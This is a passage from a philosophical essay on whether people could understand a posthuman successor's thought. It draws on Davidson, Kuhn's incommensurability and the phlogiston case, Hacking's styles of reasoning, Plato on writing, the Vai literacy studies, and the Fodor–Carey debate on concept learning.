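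He is right that Nagel leaves Davidson's reason unanswered, but the comparison understates the force of the nine-year-olds example. If the same argument leads from true premises to a false conclusion when someone else uses it, the argument is flawed, even if nobody has found the flaw yet. Davidson needs a relevant difference between himself and the nine-year-old philosopher. He could say that the nine-year-olds speak English, as we do, and that English can express the truths they miss. In that case, "our language" includes much that some of its speakers will never understand.

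The two languages for real numbers, one with a symbol for sine and one without, show what happens without that escape. The richer language contains every formula of the smaller one, but the smaller one has no translation of the formula that defines pi, so translation works in only one direction. Davidson sets such asymmetries aside in a parenthesis, although a successor that understood us while we failed to understand it would be one. His best answer is that human languages can always take on new words. That may be true, but then the dispute is about which new words people could learn to use.

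### The child who cannot follow the mate

Edward has a second criticism, which helps Davidson. Two people are playing chess while a child who knows the rules watches. One player resigns because the other could force checkmate in four moves. The players explain this and demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow, though the child does understand simpler cases. In a later note, *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, the child can follow a mate in two moves but never one in four, because the explanations are too long.

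The child has every concept that the explanation uses, such as king, move and check, but there are too many possibilities for the child to work through. Suppose the losing player has ten possible replies at each turn. In a mate in two, that player replies once, so the child has ten lines of play to consider. In a mate in four, the player replies three times, which gives a thousand lines.

A thinker can therefore fail to understand a truth that their own language can express. So Davidson can hold that any truth statable in another language is also statable in ours, and still admit that there are truths we could never understand. This breaks the link Nagel saw between Davidson's view and idealism. Likewise, we might have a complete and accurate English translation of a successor's reasoning, in words we all know, and, like the child, still not understand it.

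Missing concepts and excessive complexity call for different remedies, and only missing concepts suggest a difference in kind. If length is the only obstacle, a patient child with a notebook could check the thousand lines one at a time, and a child with a larger memory would not need the notebook. Edward stipulates that the child will never understand, but by the definition used here, a limit that extra memory would remove is a difference of degree.

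Thomas Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, makes the same distinction with sand. Earth has about 10²⁴ grains, which make around 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs, each a certain distance apart. Anyone can state the distance between two grains, but nobody will live long enough to state all the distances. Hofweber calls the whole collection *de facto* ineffable, and reserves *completely* ineffable for what people could not think or say even with unlimited time and memory. The river-keeper's model of the valley might also be only *de facto* ineffable. If engineers could in principle write down the height of every bank and the speed of the water at every point, then the river-keeper would be using truths that sentences can state, even though it has no sentences itself.

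### McGinn's dilemma

Colin McGinn, better known for arguing that human minds may be unable to solve certain problems, gives a shorter argument for a conclusion like Davidson's. In *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, he asks how anyone could think about a wholly alien scheme. One way would be to have concepts of the alien concepts. But he argues that a person must have the concept *red* to have the concept of the concept *red*. By the same reasoning, anyone with a concept of an alien concept has the alien concept too, so it is not alien. The other way is to point and say "that creature's scheme", but McGinn thinks that a speaker who does this does not know what they are talking about. He allows that there may be alien schemes, but concludes that we cannot have the concept of one.

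His two options leave out most of what people do when they talk about other people's concepts. Someone who has never studied harmony may know that musicians have a concept they call the "Neapolitan chord", that it applies to one bar of a piece and not to the next, that her teacher looks for it in slow movements, and that students often confuse it with something else. She does not have the concept, but she can do more than refer to it, because she has several true beliefs about when musicians use it. People could collect facts like these about a successor's concepts.

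McGinn could answer that musicians' concepts overlap with hers, and that he means only schemes with no overlap. He says we can understand partly different schemes perfectly well. This restriction makes his argument less relevant to a successor, which would presumably grow out of human thought or technology and deal with the same rivers and rocks.

In a footnote, McGinn doubts whether "concept" is the right word for what an alien mind works with. The river-keeper, for example, may have no concepts for us to form concepts of, in which case the first half of the dilemma does not apply to it. We would have to describe what it has instead in some other way, such as by its effects on the river, and the argument does not show that such a description would be empty.

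### Languages with different parts

Davidson and McGinn both make alien languages seem impossible to discuss, but Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, wrote a book about them, *Alien Structure* (2024). It opens with a story, which Eklund retells in *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024), about an explorer who returns from a distant planet. The planet's inhabitants have successful science, but their language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives, and nothing that logicians could restate with names, predicates and words like "every". The explorer learns their language and teaches some of them hers. They cannot believe that its simple sentences are ever true, because that would require reality to contain objects with properties.

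Eklund calls one language *alien* relative to another if it has kinds of meaningful parts, or ways of combining them, that the other lacks. For example, propositional logic joins whole sentences with "and", "or" and "not". It can use a single letter for "every dog barks", but it cannot show how that sentence is built, and so cannot show why it follows that the dog Rex barks. Predicate logic adds the missing parts, which makes it alien relative to propositional logic. A language is alien without qualification if it is alien relative to every familiar language, and *thoroughly* alien if its sentences contain unfamiliar parts instead of familiar ones. Eklund's main argument that such languages are possible is that it would be a miracle if every possible language were among those we find familiar (quoted in *Alien Structure*, Mahant's 2025 review of the book).

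Examples of such schemes are hard to find. Eklund's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* considers a language invented by the writer Jorge Luis Borges, which has no nouns. Its speakers express "the moon rose above the river" with words that mean roughly "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". This is strange, but it still uses verbs. A "flat" language might have only one kind of word, so that "Socrates Plato" was a complete sentence. But if that sentence means that Socrates stands in a certain relation to Plato, only its form is unusual. Anyone who offers an example has to explain it either in familiar terms, which makes it look familiar, or in alien terms, which leaves the audience unsure whether it means anything. Eklund reasonably replies that this shows only how hard it is to argue by example.

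A different objection is that people could borrow the alien words. Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, imagines that we overhear angels using the word "flurg" and introduce our own word for whatever they use it to refer to. Eklund answers that we would then refer to the same thing but represent it differently, because our word would not display its structure. Richardson proposes adding to the definition that our word has whatever structure matters in theirs. He concludes that human languages can represent anything that any language can, and that a language is alien because understanding it takes mental resources that people do not use for familiar ones.

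The extra stipulation gives us very little, because someone who has defined a word to have the same structure as "flurg" still cannot draw any of the conclusions that an angel would draw from a sentence containing it. Richardson accepts something close to this. He distinguishes *indirect* understanding, knowing that an utterance has a certain meaning, from *direct* understanding, thinking the thought on hearing it. He thinks people could have indirect understanding of an angelic language, but probably not direct understanding. His disagreement with Eklund is therefore mostly about which of these abilities should define "alien". Both philosophers allow that people can refer to what the angels talk about, but neither offers a way for people to grasp it.

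Beings that do not use sentences test both accounts. Maps are very different from sentences, but Mahant reports that Eklund does not count them as alien, because a map may express the same content as a set of sentences, such as that the church is north of the bridge. By this standard, the river-keeper's model could be quite familiar. Richardson considers a language that nobody could understand directly without forming mental images. If familiar languages do not require imagery, this language counts as alien on his definition, but people might still learn it, since most can form mental images.

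Eklund also considers beings that have something in place of sentences, using a story from the linguist Andrew Carstairs-McCarthy. An Earthling explains to a Martian that noun phrases refer to things, and that noun phrases combine with verb phrases to make sentences, which are true or false. The Martian assumes that sentences combine with some further unit to make a larger one, which relates to the world in a third way, and so on. The Earthling protests that human languages stop at sentences. Eklund thinks it is a good question why they stop there. If a successor used such a larger unit, translating its sentences would still leave out what it built from them.

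An alien conceptual scheme might be hard to notice. Mahant points out that a speaker could use ordinary English sentences to express alien contents, and adds that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have suggested something similar about the outputs of AI systems. Davidson saw the opposite difficulty. He imagined a minister who orders people to talk about states of the body instead of emotions and thoughts. The minister could not tell from the new vocabulary alone whether anyone had obeyed, since people might use the new phrases with the old meanings. In both cases, the only way to find out is to look at how speakers use their words.

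### Facts that nobody can state

Hofweber asks about facts rather than languages, specifically whether any facts are completely ineffable. He sees no paradox in saying that some are, because people can refer to a fact without being able to state it.

Hofweber's answer depends on what people are doing when they talk about facts. Most philosophers assume that facts are part of the world and that phrases such as "the fact that snow is white" pick them out. On this assumption, Hofweber argues, some facts are ineffable for us, and they might be well hidden. *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2* (Hofweber 2017) compares us to integers that can think. Adding, subtracting and multiplying integers always gives more integers, so integers that knew no other arithmetic would never come across a fraction and might suppose that integers were all there was. In the same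 way, our questions might only lead to facts that we can state. This would explain why everyday life and science give so little sign of a limit.

Hofweber thinks, however, that the assumption is probably false. He proposes instead that talk of facts in general generalises over sentences of our own language. "There is a fact that nobody can state" then works like an endless list of alternatives: either snow is white and nobody can state that it is, or grass is green and nobody can state that it is, and so on. Every item on the list is false, because anyone who writes it down thereby states the fact that supposedly nobody can state. So there are no ineffable facts. *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (Hofweber 2023) defends the resulting idealism, on which human minds constrain what facts there are but do not make them.

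Nagel's nine-year-olds also raise a problem for Hofweber's argument. If one of them generalised over the sentences of his own language, he too would find that every fact could be stated, and he would be entitled to say so in his sense of "fact". Adults would still know a great deal that he could not. Hofweber's argument may therefore bear more on the meaning of "fact" than on whether a successor could know things that we cannot.

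His idealism also leaves more room for a successor than it seems. It covers only the totality of facts, and he holds that the totality of *things* is completely independent of us. He sets aside forms of representation that do not use concepts, such as photographs, because his question is about what people can think or say. The river-keeper represents the valley without concepts. It could respond to the water more finely than any description allowed, and so manage the river far better than people can, even if people could state every fact about the river.

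## Incommensurability between old and new ways of thinking

Nobody has met a being like the river-keeper, but historians of science have studied many cases in which people gave up one framework for a very different one. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn examined several in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and called the theories before and after a revolution *incommensurable*. The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn claimed that Newton's physics and Aristotle's similarly lack a shared vocabulary, or shared standards, for fully stating and comparing them. We can use such cases to test the three-step argument because we know what people said before the change and what came after it.

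### Meanings and standards

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn came across the problem in the 1940s, when he was a graduate student reading Aristotle's physics. Parts of it looked like nonsense, which he found hard to believe of Aristotle. Those parts began to make sense once he stopped reading "motion" as only change of place. Aristotle's word also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change, so a falling stone was just a special case.

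Kuhn later traced such differences of meaning to the way theories sort things into kinds. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the planets circle the earth and include the sun, while in Copernicus's they circle the sun and include the earth. If a follower of Ptolemy added the Copernican kind to his vocabulary, Mars would belong to both kinds, and neither kind contains the other, since the sun is only in one and the earth only in the other. Kuhn held that the kinds in a theory's laws never overlap in this way. People use them to form expectations, and someone who put Mars in both would expect it to circle both the earth and the sun. So the astronomer has to replace his old kind with the new one. A historian can discuss both kinds together, but she cannot rely on both to explain why Mars moves as it does.

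Old and new ways of thinking can also differ in their standards for a good theory. Followers of Descartes expected a theory of motion to explain how bodies attract one another, and many rejected Newton's because it did not. After Newton's theory was accepted, physicists stopped treating the question as a scientific one until general relativity offered an answer. Kuhn thought that scientists on both sides of a revolution care about accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but that reasonable people weigh these differently and no rule settles who is right. He repeatedly denied that this makes theories impossible to compare.

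People must know what a theory's terms mean to grasp its claims, but they don't have to share its standards. Someone with other standards can understand the claims fully and still think them bad science.

### Learning a theory that one cannot translate

Davidson made the same complaint about Kuhn as about Whorf, because Kuhn uses modern language to explain pre-revolutionary science. Kuhn answered in a 1983 paper, *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, by distinguishing translation from interpretation. Melogno (2020) describes the distinction as a response to Davidson and the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

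In Kuhn's sense, a translator already knows two languages and replaces the words of a text in one with words of the other, preserving the meaning. An interpreter starts with one language and works out how speakers of an unfamiliar language use it. If she succeeds, she has learned a second language, but she may not be able to translate it into her first. Kuhn's example is the French word *doux*, which applies to honey, wool, a bland soup, a tender memory and a gentle slope. An English translator has to choose a different word for each. French speakers do not experience these uses as five meanings, and an English speaker who learns French can use *doux* without choosing between the English words.

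On this view, a historian who explains what Aristotle meant by "motion" is teaching her readers a piece of Aristotle's language, and Davidson is wrong to count the explanation as a translation. Davidson could reply that a long enough explanation is a translation, which would make the dispute partly verbal. But Kuhn's examples show that people can grasp thoughts for which their own language has no equivalent. People might therefore be able to learn a successor's language even if nobody could translate it into ours.

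However, an interpreter needs speakers or texts to learn from. Kuhn could learn how Aristotle thought from Aristotle's books, but people who wonder about a way of thinking that does not exist yet have no such source, just as Aristotle had nothing by Newton to read.

### Dephlogisticated air

One of Kuhn's favourite examples was the chemistry of burning. For most of the eighteenth century, chemists thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. They believed a metal was a compound of phlogiston and a powdery *calx*. In their view, heating the metal in air drove the phlogiston out and left the calx, and heating the calx with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, restored the metal. A fire needed air because the air took up the phlogiston, and a candle under a jar went out when the air could hold no more.

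In 1774, the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected the gas it gave off. According to *Chemical Revolution*, a set of lecture slides, he observed that candles flared in the gas, charcoal glowed brighter, and recently suffocated mice revived. Priestley reasoned that the gas could take up so much phlogiston because it contained so little to begin with, and he named it "dephlogisticated air".

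The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier concluded that burning substances take something in from the air. A calx, on his account, is a metal combined with this gas, which explains why it weighs more than the metal did. He called the gas oxygen and had no use for phlogiston. Some of the older chemists' statements survive if we replace "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen", but others do not:

| Statement in phlogiston chemistry | What becomes of it in Lavoisier's |
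|---|---|
| Heating the red calx of mercury gives off dephlogisticated air. | True of oxygen. |
| A mouse lives longer in dephlogisticated air than in common air. | True of oxygen. |
| Dephlogisticated air is air that has lost its phlogiston. | False, since there is no phlogiston to lose. |
| A candle under a jar goes out because the air is full of phlogiston. | The candle does go out, but because too little oxygen is left. |
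| Metals resemble one another because they all contain phlogiston. | Nothing replaces the explanation. |

If Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen, he seems to have said that oxygen is air without phlogiston. If it did not, he seems to have said nothing true about the gas he discovered. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that the phrase's reference changes from one use to the next, because what a speaker refers to depends on what lies behind that use. When Priestley reported that he had breathed dephlogisticated air and that his chest felt light for some time afterwards, he was talking about the gas he had collected, so he referred to oxygen and told the truth. But he referred to nothing when he had in mind whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air.

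Kitcher's approach explains how Priestley could learn so much about oxygen with the wrong theory. It works less well for a sentence such as "The mice lived longer in dephlogisticated air because it had more room for the phlogiston they breathed out." The first half translates easily, but the second half, which explains the first, has no equivalent. Kuhn made a similar objection in his 1983 paper, arguing that if a translator writes "oxygen" in one place, "air with extra oxygen" in another and something else in a third, readers will not see why Priestley thought these statements belonged together. In some sentences, Priestley would also not have distinguished the gas in his jar from air without phlogiston, because he took them to be the same thing, and it is unclear how Kitcher could decide what he was referring to.

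Kitcher's method therefore recovers much of what Priestley referred to, but not his reasoning. A reader has to spend an afternoon learning some phlogiston chemistry to follow that reasoning.

Priestley was in some ways like a person today who talks about a successor. In 1774 he could not state Lavoisier's theory, but he could refer to the gas it would later describe, recognise that gas by its effects and predict what it would do to a mouse. Only people who had the later theory could tell when his words referred to something real and when they referred to nothing. Similarly, some of what people now say about successors may be true and some may be about nothing, and no one may yet be able to tell which is which.

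The dispute also involved standards for judging theories. According to Hasok Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Kitcher grants that the two theories fitted the evidence about equally well at first. Kitcher thinks new evidence from the 1780s, especially about weights, decided against phlogiston. Kuhn pointed out that in giving up phlogiston, chemists lost their explanation of why metals are alike. A chemist who cared more about that explanation than about weights had a reason to keep phlogiston, and Priestley defended it until he died in 1804. But the two sides could still agree on measurements such as the weight of a calx, and *Perceptual Change in the Chemical Revolution* argues against Kuhn that chemical practice stayed largely continuous through the discovery of oxygen.

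### Hacking's styles of reasoning

The philosopher Ian Hacking's claim goes further than Kuhn's because it concerns how people find things out, as well as what they believe. In *"Style" for Historians and Philosophers*, first given as a talk in 1991, he adopts the historian A. C. Crombie's list of six styles of scientific thinking, which includes mathematical postulation, experiment, classification and statistics. Hacking holds that each style introduces new kinds of objects and new kinds of sentences, and that these sentences can be true or false only within that style. In *Probable reasoning and its novelties* (2015), he explains that the new object in statistics is the population.

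A Florentine of 1400 knew that many children died and that some people reached eighty. But the sentence "Life expectancy at birth in Florence is 31 years" describes an average across a population, not how long any particular person lives. Checking it requires recording deaths by age, working out what share of people survive to each age, and averaging the years lived. Before anybody reasoned like this, nothing would have counted as checking it. Hacking would say that the sentence was not yet up for judgement as true or false, which is different from being false or unknown.

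A natural objection is that Florentines were dying at some rate whether or not anyone could calculate it, and that historians can now estimate the figure for 1400. Hacking's reply rests on his view that, for sentences like this one, people can identify the fact that makes the sentence true only through the method for investigating it. That seems to show only that people need the method to *state* the fact, since the burials took place without it. The safer conclusion is that a new style lets people make and judge statements that nobody could make or judge before. Whether the style also creates what those statements are about remains open.

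Hacking also calls styles "self-authenticating", since there is no higher standard that they must directly meet. If a successor had a new style of reasoning, people could not say whether its characteristic claims were true, and they would have no neutral method for judging whether the style was any good. This is the closest the philosophy of science comes to claiming that people's judgements about a successor must be mistaken or empty.

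Hacking limits how far this incommensurability extends. He exempts ordinary sentences, including reports of what people observe, and he does not count logic as a style, because people everywhere make deductions and inductions. Suppose two towns in 1400 sell annuities, which pay the buyer a yearly sum for life. One charges everyone the same price, while the other sets prices by age from a table that its treasurer got from a stranger. The treasurer cannot judge the table itself, but after thirty years he can see which town still has money, and this takes only counting and ordinary induction. Hacking notes that many scientists today use statistics in much the same way, following a recipe or a computer package without understanding the principles.

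### Whether the reasons come before the framework

If people who held the old theory before a revolution could not understand the new one, or shared no standards with its supporters, it is hard to see how they could have had good reasons to switch. Michael Friedman tried to explain how they could in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001). He accepts much of what Kuhn says about revolutions. He also adapts Immanuel Kant's idea that some principles have to be in place before people can test anything by experience, but thinks these principles change over time.

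Kindi (2011), in *The Challenge of Scientific Revolutions*, sets out the three conditions that Friedman places on a rational change:

1. The new framework contains the old one as a special case that holds approximately under certain conditions.
2. The concepts and basic principles of the new framework develop out of the old ones by a series of natural steps.
3. New philosophical ideas motivate those steps and help to define what counts as a reasonable one.

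Friedman calls the first kind of reason retrospective, and admits that it does not solve the problem. Physicists can derive Newton's law of gravity as an approximation from Einstein's general relativity, but nobody had that theory before 1915. The harder task is to explain how the new framework became a "live option" for people who still held the old one.

Friedman (2002), in *Kant, Kuhn, and the Rationality of Science*, argues that rational communication between otherwise incommensurable frameworks is made possible largely by philosophical reflection on basic principles. His main example is Einstein. During the nineteenth century, mathematicians developed geometries that contradict Euclid's, and Hermann von Helmholtz and Henri Poincaré disagreed about whether experience or convention determines which geometry to use for physical space. A physicist who had followed this debate could see why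 someone might treat the geometry of space as an open question, even if he thought Einstein's answer was wrong.

So only some of the reasons existed before the framework did. In 1900, a physicist could have had good reasons to think the geometry of space was unsettled. He could also have known that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. That was a reason to suspect that something was missing, but it did not point to Einstein's theory, and astronomers spent years looking for an unseen planet. Reasons to accept general relativity in particular existed only once Einstein had formulated it, which was still before most physicists accepted it.

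Friedman's critics doubt that he has shown even this much. Kindi objects that he describes what rational scientific progress would have to be like without showing that science actually progressed that way. *Dynamics of Reason and the Kantian Project* (2022) argues against the idea that successive frameworks form a converging series. Friedman cannot say that they converge on the world as it really is, because that would conflict with his Kantian outlook, and the paper argues that his appeal to an ideal that reason strives for does not establish convergence either. Phlogiston theory is also a problem for him, since no special conditions make it approximately true in Lavoisier's chemistry. If frameworks always converged, people could predict that a successor would keep our best theories as special cases. That is a reasonable guess about Newton's mechanics, which engineers still use to steer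 spacecraft, but it is not a safe one about everything we believe.

The problem may also be less severe than philosophers suggest. Bas van Fraassen, whom Kindi also discusses, thinks that a new theory can look absurd or meaningless from within the old one, so scientists need something like an emotion to move to the new theory. Ernan McMullin replied that Galileo's revolution in mechanics required nothing like this, because it proceeded in small steps and scientists never faced a choice between two finished theories. If a successor's framework also developed in small steps, people might have reasons for each step even if they had no reason at the start to accept the final framework.

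### Plato on writing

The spread of writing is a useful test of how well people can judge a new way of thinking in advance, because Plato criticised writing near the start of a literate culture and we know much of what happened next. In the *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as a way to make people wiser and improve their memories. Thamus answers that people will instead stop using their memories, rely on external marks, and seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that written words are like figures in a painting, which look alive but cannot answer questions. He also objects that a reader with a question can only find the same words again, and that a text reaches people just as easily whether or not they can understand it.

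Plato had some experience of literacy when he judged it. He wrote books himself, and *Rethinking the Goody Myth* (Cole and Cole, 2006) reports the view of the anthropologist Jack Goody and the critic Ian Watt that alphabetic literacy was widespread in Athens by the fifth century BC. But the libraries, written sciences and mass schooling that grew out of it did not yet exist.

Several of his points have held up well. Literate people rely on external records, and teachers know students who can repeat a textbook but cannot answer a question about it. Texts also reach readers they were not written for, and the author is usually not there to correct a misreading.

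Most of the benefits of writing that he missed came from the features he disliked. He thought it a fault that a text always gives the same answer, but Ptolemy could use Babylonian eclipse records more than eight hundred years old to work out the moon's motion in the second century AD because they had not changed. Likewise, a written proof cannot defend itself, but thousands of strangers can check it line by line. Although Plato thought highly of mathematics, the dialogue gives no hint that writing would help people build sciences too large for any one person to remember.

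A plausible reason for this pattern is that the losses Plato worried about were to practices he already knew, such as memorising and arguing face to face, while the gains came from practices that hardly existed yet. This is only one case, but it suggests that people looking ahead to a new way of thinking will describe what it threatens better than what it makes possible.

His judgement was neither simply mistaken nor empty, although the three-step argument would predict one or the other if literate thought differed enough from earlier thought. Lifelong readers still understand what he valued, and some agree with him.

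### Literacy among the Vai

Writing may not have changed human thought in kind, in which case Plato's partial success proves little. Many twentieth-century psychologists thought it had, because they believed literacy produced abstract and logical thinking. Their evidence came largely from comparing people who had been to school with people who had not. But people learn much besides reading at school, so these studies could not show whether literacy made the difference.

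The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a way to separate literacy from schooling among the Vai of Liberia, where they did fieldwork from 1973 to 1978 (Spinuzzi 2018, *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*). The Vai have their own script, in which each character stands for a syllable. Scribner and Cole (1978) report in *Literacy without Schooling* that between 20 and 25 percent of Vai men could read and write it. They learned it from one another, without schools or professional teachers, and used it for letters, business accounts and lists of gifts at funerals. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who were literate but unschooled with people who were neither literate nor schooled.

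They began by giving more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests. The tests included sorting objects, remembering lists and drawing conclusions from syllogisms. People who had been to school did better. But the 1978 paper reports no significant difference on any of these tests between men who could read the Vai script and people who could not read at all, though Cole and Cole mention one exception, that script readers were better at sorting geometric figures in several ways. On the memory test, the script produced neither the improvement Theuth promised nor the forgetfulness Thamus feared. That test measured only how well people learned lists, however, and few Vai depended on writing as heavily as Plato's readers came to.

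A second set of tests looked for a general ability to analyse language. Vai literates were somewhat better at certain tasks, such as explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, but people who did well on one task did not tend to do well on the others.

Scribner and Cole then looked at how the Vai used their script. Because Vai men often wrote letters to people in other towns, the researchers taught participants a board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it, both face to face and in a dictated letter. Men who knew the script gave much fuller explanations in both cases. They almost always began by saying what sort of thing they were about to describe, as Vai letters do. The script also has no spaces between words, so readers try out strings of syllables aloud until they recognise a word. Another experiment therefore had participants listen to sentences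 that a speaker had broken into single syllables. Advanced readers of the script understood these best, but had no advantage when the speaker paused between whole words.

The effects of literacy were real but narrow. On every task, even those where literate people did best, some people who could not read also scored high. This is strong evidence that learning to write does not by itself give a person a different kind of mind.

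The Vai research is weaker evidence about what writing does to a society over centuries. Goody objected that psychological tests capture short-term effects on individuals and miss those that build up as people find new uses for writing. The Vai script was only about 150 years old, and its users had no large body of written science to study. Algebra, for example, may need a long written tradition before anyone can learn it, and a person who learns it acquires concepts that nobody in an oral culture had. The difference between the two cultures would then lie in their conceptual frameworks, while people's minds would be much the same in both.

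### Human brains on both sides

Aristotle and Kuhn, Priestley and Lavoisier, and the literate and non-literate Vai all had human brains, senses and childhoods, which limits what we can learn from these cases about a posthuman successor. Individuals could also move from one way of thinking to the other. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan published a defence of phlogiston in 1787 and had given it up by 1791, and he did not need a different kind of brain to do so. Even when chemists disagreed about what burning was, they agreed on what happened to candles and mice and on how much a piece of metal weighed.

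History therefore counts against the general principle that nobody can say anything justified across a change of framework, since Priestley and Plato both did. It gives no direct evidence against the middle version of the claim, that the make-up of our minds would prevent us from ever grasping a successor's thoughts, because no historical case involved minds of a different make-up. Small steps are also less reassuring here, because each step towards a successor might require a change in the brain. The people who took part in Galileo's revolution could follow each step as it came, but people whose brains stayed unchanged might be able to follow only the first few steps towards a successor.

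Kuhn compared scientific revolutions to the formation of new species. He thought that as disciplines divide, incommensurability keeps them apart the way barriers to interbreeding keep species apart. A chemist can learn another specialty with a few years of study. But a posthuman might literally be a new species, and study might not be enough for a human to understand how it thinks.

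## Acquiring concepts one cannot yet express

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that study never gives anyone a concept they could not already express. If he was right, Priestley already had the means to express Lavoisier's theory, and people either already have the means to express a successor's thoughts or will never gain those means by reasoning. The psychologist Susan Carey disagrees. Her main evidence is that small children acquire concepts they could not previously express by learning to count.

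### Fodor's argument

Fodor believed that people think in an inner language, and in *The Language of Thought* (1975) he asked whether learning could add anything to it. Cain, in *50,000 Innate Concepts*, explains that Fodor took learning a concept to mean forming and confirming a hypothesis about it. Suppose a teacher shows a student cards and tells her which are "blick". The student guesses that "blick" means red, sees a red card that is not blick, and eventually settles on "red and square". She has learned a word, but she could make the correct guess only because she could already think about things that are both red and square.

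The argument generalises from cases like this:

1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and confirming it.
2. A correct hypothesis about what a concept applies to already expresses that concept.
3. Learners can form only hypotheses that they can already express.
4. So learners can already express every concept they learn.

For a concept like *red*, which is not made of simpler ones, the correct hypothesis is just that it applies to red things. Nobody can form that hypothesis without already having the concept. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, Fodor therefore thought no language a person learns can express more than their inner language already does. He also thought few everyday concepts are made of simpler ones, and concluded that most are innate, including, notoriously, the concept of a carburettor.

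As Cain explains, Fodor allowed that an experience might *trigger* an innate concept, so a concept could be innate without being present at birth. Triggering differs from learning because the experience gives the person no evidence for anything. If a knock on the head left someone able to think about quarks, the knock would have caused the ability without being a reason for any belief about quarks.

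The argument leaves two possibilities for a successor. If its concepts are combinations of ours, we can already state its thoughts, though the statements might be too long for anyone to follow. If even one of its basic concepts is missing from our minds and cannot be triggered, no lesson could supply it, and we would need something like brain surgery. In that case, if we cannot grasp the successor's thoughts now (the weak version of the claim), we never could without being altered (the middle version).

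The third premise is hard to dispute. *Fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on a linguistics blog, treats it as indisputable that nobody can test hypotheses without a stock of possible hypotheses to choose from. The first premise is weaker. In a debate quoted in the post, Fodor defended it by saying that this theory of learning is "the only one we've got". He would therefore have to give up the conclusion if someone produced another theory.

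### Learning to count

Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, describes three ways of dealing with quantity that do not depend on counting. Babies can keep track of up to three or four objects, and use this ability to choose which of two buckets of crackers to crawl to. They can also estimate the size of a larger group, but nobody can tell ten things from eleven this way. The third ability comes with language and distinguishes one thing from several, as English does with "a dog" and "dogs". None of these abilities lets a child think of exactly seven things.

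American middle-class children learn to recite the number words, and to point at one object per word, shortly after their second birthday. They take another year and a half to two years to learn that counting gives the number of objects.

Psychologists follow their progress with the *give-a-number* task. In the version that *Early number word learning* describes, an experimenter puts a pile of plastic cars in front of a child and asks the child to give one to a puppet. If the child succeeds, the experimenter asks for two, then three and so on, going down by one after a mistake. A child is a "two-knower" if he gives two cars correctly at least two times out of three but cannot do the same for three. A child who can reliably give five is a "cardinal-principle knower", someone who understands that the last word of a count is the number of things counted.

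Carey reports that children start as one-knowers, who understand "one" but treat every other number word as meaning something like "some". They learn "two" seven to nine months later, then "three", and then "four". A child who knows only "one" and "two" may be able to recite the numbers up to ten and still hand over a fistful of toy cars when the experimenter asks for four. Soon after learning "four", usually at about three and a half, children can suddenly use all the number words they can recite.

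These children show the same level of number knowledge on other tests, so they are not simply misunderstanding the game. A one-knower also does not know what number results when someone adds one object to a group of five. Carey later accepted evidence that some children know, before they understand counting, that words further along the list stand for larger numbers, so the change may be less abrupt than she first thought.

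Carey's explanation is a process she calls *bootstrapping*, in which a learner starts with symbols whose meaning is not yet understood. Carey (2004), in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, admits that nobody can really pull themselves up by their own bootstraps, but keeps the name because she is explaining a kind of learning that many people have argued is impossible. For counting, it works like this:

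1. The child memorises "one, two, three, four, five…" as a list, with no more meaning than "a, b, c, d, e…".
2. Separately, the child learns what the first few words mean by matching groups of objects to remembered examples, such as a pair for "two".
3. The child notices that these meaningful words are also the first words of the list.
4. The child sees an analogy between moving one word along the list and adding one object to a group.
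5. The child guesses that this holds for the whole list, so that each word stands for one more than the word before it.

After the last step, "seven" means exactly seven to the child. At first she had only a word with a place in a list, and the word acquired its meaning later. She did not learn this meaning by testing the hypothesis that "seven" means seven, because she could not have formed that hypothesis at the start. If this is right, Fodor's first premise is false.

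Defenders of Fodor can reply that the final guess only combines "next word" with "one more", both of which the child already understood. Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination*, doubts Carey's account of number. *Origins of numbers* proposes that people compose number concepts in an inner language that they also use for geometry. Carey's critics Lance Rips and Susan Hespos add that if a process leads from the old concepts to the new ones, it must be possible to translate between them. Carey (2011), in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, answers that the child is building a new language from old materials, which is different from translating the new language into the old one.

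Her most useful evidence comes from adults. She points out that the Pirahã and Munduruku of the Amazon, who have no full list of number words, do not develop exact concepts of larger numbers. Neither do *homesigners*, deaf people who have grown up without a sign language and communicate with their own gestures. These adults have mature brains, so brain growth alone is not enough to produce the concepts. If they nevertheless had the means, in Fodor's sense, to express "exactly seven" all along, then whole communities can have the means to express a thought without ever having the thought. In that case, we could not tell whether we have the means to express a successor's thoughts by looking at what we can say today.

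If Carey is right, a two-year-old's way of thinking about number differs in kind from an adult's, because no amount of speed, memory or information in terms the child already understands would enable the child to think of exactly seven. Yet nearly every child in a counting culture comes to think about number as adults do, so a difference in kind need not be permanent. If Fodor is right, number is not an example of such a difference.

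### Dividing numbers and clay

Children who have learned to count have to unlearn part of what they know about numbers when they reach fractions. For a six-year-old, numbers are what you count with, and every number has a next one. No fraction comes next after one half, because there are always more fractions between one half and any larger fraction. Carey notes that about half of the college-bound American students who take the SAT, a university entrance test, do not understand fractions and decimals, despite years of lessons from teachers who understand them.

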